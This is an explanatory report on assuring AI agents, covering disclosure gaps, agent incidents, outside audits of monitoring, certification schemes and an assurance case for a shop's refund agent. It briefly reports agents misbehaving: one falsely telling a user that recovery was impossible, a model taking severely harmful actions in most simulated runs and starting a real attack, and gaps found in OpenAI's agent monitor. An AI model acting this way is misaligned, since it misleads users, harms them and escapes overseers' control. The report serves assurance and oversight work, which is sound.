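The AI Agent Index gives the broadest view of what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025 and had either many users or an important developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, without testing the agents themselves, and a second person reviewed every entry. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

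Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information. More specifically:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- Three had documented testing by an outside party.
- Four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.
- Nine had published results on capability benchmarks.
- 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent.

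Business workflow agents, the category closest to the shop's refund agent, had the largest gaps. Information was missing from 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. For many, the public documentation did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. A shop that buys such an agent would have to get this information through its contract.

The sample excludes specialised agents, such as a product built only to handle refunds. It describes the market at the end of 2025, and some developers have probably published more since then.

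### What companies do in practice

An empty field in the index means that the researchers found no public information. They record a confirmed absence differently. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside company tested the security of its Breeze agents, but does not publish the method or results. The testing may have been thorough, but customers who rely on the website cannot find out, unlike an assessor with a right to see documents.

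A company that publishes a lot can still have gaps in its practice. Anthropic publishes more than most, yet it acknowledged in its July account that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The incidents took place in an outside partner's test environment, not in a customer product, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic monitors its products. But no disclosure index would have revealed the gap in log monitoring, which became public only because the company investigated an incident.

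Surveys could reveal some of the practices that companies don't publish, but the best-known ones mostly measure adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents. A company that tests recovery every month and one that has never tried it would count equally toward that figure. Wolters Kluwer's study of kill switches in banks comes closer to measuring resilience, but it covers only one industry.

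Even a large survey of testing would depend on honest and well-informed answers. Most managers would probably say yes if asked whether they monitor their agents, and Anthropic could truthfully have said before July that it kept transcripts of its tests. It would be more useful to ask respondents when they last tested recovery, which faults the test included, how long recovery took, and what share of runs someone reviewed.

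### What field evidence adds to tests

The incidents involved combinations of conditions that a tester might not have thought to include. At PocketOS, a powerful access token was stored in an unrelated file. The hosting company allowed 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through its website, but deleted data immediately when the request came from a program. The backups still existed but appeared to be gone. Each of these conditions would have been fairly harmless on its own. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real company's web address.

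Field evidence also shows how people's actions affect recovery. Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. Crane first contacted Railway through a public post, and his customers rebuilt bookings by hand. A simulated payment service does not reproduce these actions, though they can determine most of the recovery time. The harness in Xu's experiments recovered within about a second of starting. Railway's technical recovery took at most 30 minutes, less than 2% of the time that PocketOS went without its current data. A faster restoration tool would have made almost no difference, but a phone line staffed at the weekend might have saved a day.

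The gap between test results and field evidence was clearest for Mythos 5. Of the two versions Anthropic compared before release, the one it chose did slightly worse on its alignment tests, but the difference was within the range it had seen between earlier runs. Nothing in the tests indicated behaviour as serious as the incident. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed realistic and artificial signs and had no permitted solution.

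After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The original tests had apparently measured behavior quite accurately, but in the wrong situations. The new results don't settle how the models would behave on the real internet, because in every harmful run the model wrote, correctly, that its surroundings were at least partly fake.

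Testers can repeat a test and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do with an incident. The research model stopped its real attack, but in reruns it usually continued. A single incident can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

The shop can use published incidents to design its own tests. It could leave a payment key that the refund agent doesn't need in a file in its test environment and see whether the agent uses it. It could also have the agent falsely tell an employee that a payment is irreversible, and time how long the employee takes to check with the payment service.

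## Independent audits, assurance cases and certificates

Companies produce most of the evidence about their own agents, and they decide which tests to run and which results to publish. An outside assessor can choose tests that the company would avoid, and has less reason to leave out a bad result. The assessor's findings depend on how much access the company gives.

### What each level of access reveals

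Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the shop's refund agent keeps to its £200 limit.

With access only to outputs, the assessor submits 50 complaints about £350 coffee machines, and the agent never pays without approval. At 95% confidence, the agent could still break the limit in up to 6% of such cases. The assessor also can't tell whether the harness enforces the limit or the limit is only a sentence in the instructions, which a cleverly worded complaint might override.

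With the logs and configuration, the assessor can read the code that enforces the limit and match large payments to approvals. Interviews with staff may reveal something missing from the logs and configuration, such as an old script engineers use to send payments by another route when the harness is down.

Access to a model's weights and internal calculations helps an assessor investigate whether the model performs differently when it recognises a test. The shop rents its model, so only the model company could grant this access. A review of the refund agent does not need it for most purposes, because payments and permissions lie outside the model.

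*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a review in which outsiders had deep access to OpenAI. The two reviewers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's prompts and settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in the system's coverage.

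METR's 61-page report went to OpenAI, and a shorter account was published in October. It covers the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI had finished some changes already under way. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but that METR has not checked this. Audit contracts should therefore fund a second visit, or readers will have only the company's word that the repairs worked.

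### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and its security. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on the audit.

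| Level | Length | Access and methods | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, some settings and the company's own statements; auditors run their own tests | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews; auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
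| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

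The scale is most useful for showing how much of an audit's conclusion rests on the company's own statements. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of those statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered, but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A regulator could ask the refund agent's assessor how much of its conclusion rests on the company's statements.

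A single assurance level may not show both how much access the auditors had and how many systems they examined. The METR review lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but the reviewers had much more access to code and staff than that level involves. They also examined only one system. An audit report should therefore state access and coverage separately.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out or sell AI assessments, so they could benefit if companies adopted the proposal. But the paper also lists what even the most expensive audits could miss, which a sales document would probably leave out.

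### Certificates for a company and for an agent

Few buyers of a refund agent will commission their own audit. They are more likely to receive a certificate from the vendor, which may cover either the vendor's organisation or the agent itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover an organisation's system for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks whether the system works in practice. A vendor could pass even if its agent sometimes makes the same payment twice, provided the vendor has a working process for finding and correcting such faults.

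AIUC-1 covers a named agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says the process involves reviewing live code, configuration and logs, then sending the agent thousands of hostile prompts. This is much closer to what the shop needs to know.

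| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who checks compliance | A certification body, under the eye of an accreditation body | Auditors accredited by AIUC |
| Who tests the agent | Nobody has to | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Who pays | The organisation that wants the certificate | The agent's vendor |
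| How often | A three-year certificate with yearly checks | A yearly audit, with technical tests at least every three months |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with the credit ratings that companies bought before the 2008 financial crisis from agencies that had a reason to please them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps applicants find and close gaps before the audit. International rules forbid certifiers of management systems to consult for the companies they certify.

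AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay when an insured agent caused a loss. This gives them an incentive to be careful, but only where AIUC has insured the agent and the policy covers the harm. The incentive is also weaker for harms that go unnoticed, since a customer who doesn't know she was owed £60 won't make a claim.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which developed SOC 2 reports, to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification would address Zeltser's criticism only if someone other than AIUC ran the tests or decided who passed.

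A buyer should also compare the certificate's details with the agent it will use. If the vendor replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, the latest results may describe the old model for three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the results of the latest retest. AIUC warns in its response to the Financial Stability Board (July 2026) that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the agent properly.

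### The UK's work on outside assurance

The UK government has concentrated on the people who carry out AI assurance. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies doubts about the quality of assurance services, shortages of skills, poor access to information and too little joint research. When the government published the roadmap that September, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

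The roadmap describes three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. The government chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Technical standards were still developing, and a certificate for an assurance method could suggest a consensus that did not exist.

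In June 2026 the government set up a consortium for an initial year, whose members include UKAS and the National Physical Laboratory. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need. All three were still in progress a year after the roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*. There is also an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but none of these measures gives assessors a right to see a company's logs.

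The government's own testers have no such right either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models. In September, the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed after 17 days.

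Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for assurance firms that work on critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. The government's doubts about timing are a reasonable objection to a general badge for "AI assurance", but a weaker one to accreditation for a narrow task. UKAS could check whether a laboratory runs a lost-reply test competently and counts the payments correctly, even while experts disagree about how to measure an agent's honesty.

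### Cost, secrecy and immature measures

Brundage and colleagues' estimates are for companies that develop frontier AI, and even the cheapest audit on their scale would cost far more than a shop could justify for one refund agent. Customers of the same vendor can share an audit, however. If 500 shops use the same product, a $400,000 audit costs each shop $800. Each shop would still need to check its own returns policy, limits and permissions, which the shared audit can't cover.

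Companies also worry about trade secrets and security. To address this, an assessor can work on the company's premises or devices, and the public can receive a shortened report. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, though only on small systems that were not in live use. Keeping test items secret also helps the assessor, because a company that sees them can prepare for them. But readers of a shortened report cannot check its conclusions, so a regulator should insist on seeing the full version.

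Auditors are harder to make independent when the companies they audit pay them. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors, and for auditors with enough other income to afford losing a client. For AAL-3, they require the auditor's funding to come from someone other than the audited company. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. Disclosure alone seems too weak, because a reader who learns that an auditor depends on its client still doesn't know which findings the auditor softened.

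The objection about immature measures is partly right. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, and a poor metric gives a poor result even when an independent auditor applies it. But auditors can already report measures that need no further research, such as the number of double payments in the payment service's ledger, and leave out those with no agreed meaning, such as a score for "trustworthiness".

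### An assurance case for the refund agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Unlike a certificate, it includes the reasoning behind the result, so a regulator can dispute a particular step.

The case for the shop's agent might make this claim:

*Refund agent 4.2, with harness 1.9, instructions 31, returns policy 12 and the named model version, may settle complaints in English about damaged or missing goods from UK orders. It may pay up to £200 per order without approval. No single fault will cost the shop more than £5,000 or send one customer's details to another.*

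Complaints outside this range go to staff. The claim does not rule out incorrect refunds, and the shop accepts occasional small mistakes.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Records: an auditor can decide whether each refund followed the rules | A month of refunds matched, in both directions, to the payment service's record; an approval for every refund above £200; a copy of the log that the shop's administrators can't alter | The log may leave out something the model read |
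| Recovery: after a lost, missing or late reply, the agent pays the customer once and records it correctly | No wrong payments in 299 different complaints for each kind of fault; a test that stops the agent in the middle of a payment | The real payment service may behave differently from the simulated one |
| Rare severe failures: limits outside the model and checks by staff contain the damage | Tests of the limits; attacks by people who adapt to the defences; regular checks of live decisions | There may be another route to the payment service, or a rare and expensive error |

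The recovery tests support the claim that fewer than 1% of these faults lead to a wrong payment. If two such faults happen a day, the shop should expect no more than one wrong payment every 50 days, which is tolerable for £60 refunds.

The same approach fails for customers' details. Suppose the agent handles 2,995 test complaints without a disclosure, which supports a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 72,000 complaints a month, it could still disclose 72 customers' details. The shop therefore needs a safeguard in ordinary software. The harness can take the recipient's address from the order, so the model cannot choose it, and can restrict each run to one customer's records. The assessor then has to examine a few functions and check that the agent has no other way to send email. Mistakes in the shop's customer records would remain a risk.

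Limits on individual payments are not enough to enforce the £5,000 ceiling, because many small overpayments can add up. The faulty returns policy, which overpaid 6 in 100 customers, took the shop past £5,000 after about 18.5 hours. If staff check five random decisions an hour, they will have checked 90 after 18 hours, and the chance that none of those is an overpayment is 0.94⁹⁰, or about 0.4%. At five minutes each, the checks take 25 minutes of staff time an hour.

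This evidence is weaker for rarer errors. If the agent wrongly pays £200 in 1 of 100 complaints, the shop reaches the ceiling in 25 hours. By then staff will have checked 125 decisions, and there is a 28% chance that they will have found no error (0.99¹²⁵). The shop could reduce that chance by checking large refunds more often than small ones. Both figures assume that staff recognise an error when they see it.

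The doubts also add up. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the subclaims about records and recovery, and 90% confident in the one about severe failures, the confidence that all three are true could be as low as 80%. It would be higher if the doubts overlapped, for example because all three subclaims depended on the same payment record. The shop then has to decide whether that is good enough. Similarly, in AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund, the institution, not the assessor, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

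### When the case expires

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The refund case should therefore expire when a named component changes, when the shop uses the agent outside the stated range, or after a serious incident. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because customers and fraudsters change even if the agent doesn't.

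An assumption can also fail without any change at the shop. Suppose the payment service starts keeping reference numbers for only 24 hours. A retry after two days could now pay a customer twice, so the recovery subclaim no longer holds for long breakdowns. The shop would learn this in time only if its contract required the payment service to announce such changes.

AIUC favours targeted retesting when the company can show which parts a change leaves unaffected. Companies can show this much more easily for some changes than for others.

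| What changes | Tests to rerun | Evidence the shop can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All tests of decisions, attacks and recovery | Tests of limits that the harness enforces, and of the log's protection against alteration |
| Prompt | All test decisions and known attacks; recovery tests if the new text could affect retries | The same, if the harness is unchanged |
| Tool | Recovery tests for that tool and a match of its effects to the log; decision and attack tests if the model reads its output | Tests of unrelated tools |
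| Permission | Tests just below and above the new limit, attacks that exploit it, and the calculation of possible losses | Decision tests for cases the agent could already settle |

Even a small model update may change how often the agent checks before it retries a payment, so the shop has to repeat the recovery tests as well as the decision tests.

A new sentence in the prompt can also affect decisions unrelated to its subject. A rule about Christmas returns, for example, might make the agent more generous in July. The shop can reduce the checking by running the new version on 2,995 complaints that the old version decided correctly. If 3% of the decisions differ, staff have to check only about 90 complaints, which takes seven and a half hours instead of 250 hours. Each test should also include some new complaints, in case the developers have tuned the prompt to the old ones.

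The size of a change to a tool doesn't reliably indicate its risk. If the order database starts to return prices in pence instead of pounds, the price of a £60 kettle becomes 6,000, and the model may read that as £6,000. A new order look-up that includes customers' own notes gives strangers another place to hide instructions, so the shop has to repeat the attack tests as well.

Raising the limit from £200 to £500 doesn't change the model, but it increases the damage the agent can do. Ten fraudulent refunds, instead of 25, would use up the £5,000 ceiling. The agent would also decide complaints worth between £200 and £500 without an employee, so the shop would need test decisions from that range. If the shop lowered the limit to £100, it would mainly need to check that the harness enforced the new figure.

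These retests show whether the technical case still holds. Whether a change is a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act is a separate legal question.

### Continuous assurance

Planned retests depend on somebody noticing a change. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that employees without engineering training had built in an aerospace company's legal department. When asked, nobody knew how people would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would receive the alert.

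In July 2026, Levy and Berger proposed a list of minimum conditions for each agent, which software would check on a schedule and after relevant changes. They call this list a readiness contract. For the refund agent, it might require that:

- the order database and payment service respond in the expected format
- the agent's access rights are still valid
- the agent can read the current returns policy
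- a few sample complaints get the expected decisions
- a named employee is responsible for the agent and will receive the alert

A failed check would alert the responsible person to what had broken and how to fix it. It could also suspend use of an important agent. These checks can find an expired password within minutes, but a fault in the agent's judgement is harder to catch. If a check used 20 sample complaints with the same mix as those in live use, there would be a 71% chance that the faulty policy affected at least one of them.

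Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor by customising ChatGPT. It reads a description of an agent and the available evidence, then reports what it has confirmed and what remains unknown. They tried it on six scenarios, such as a missing source document, a tool error and an agent without an owner. In all six, its findings matched the answers they had written beforehand, including two where the right answer was that the evidence didn't allow a conclusion.

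Six successes are very weak evidence of accuracy. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real problems, the auditor's error rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure false alarms or how much faster companies recovered. The prototype also needs a separate scheduler to run continuously.

The auditor is also built on a language model, so an update could change its judgement just as it could change the refund agent's. Levy and Berger suggest a fixed set of regression tests for the auditor as future work. Until these exist, the shop could use ordinary scripts for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a password still works, and have an employee review the auditor's other findings.
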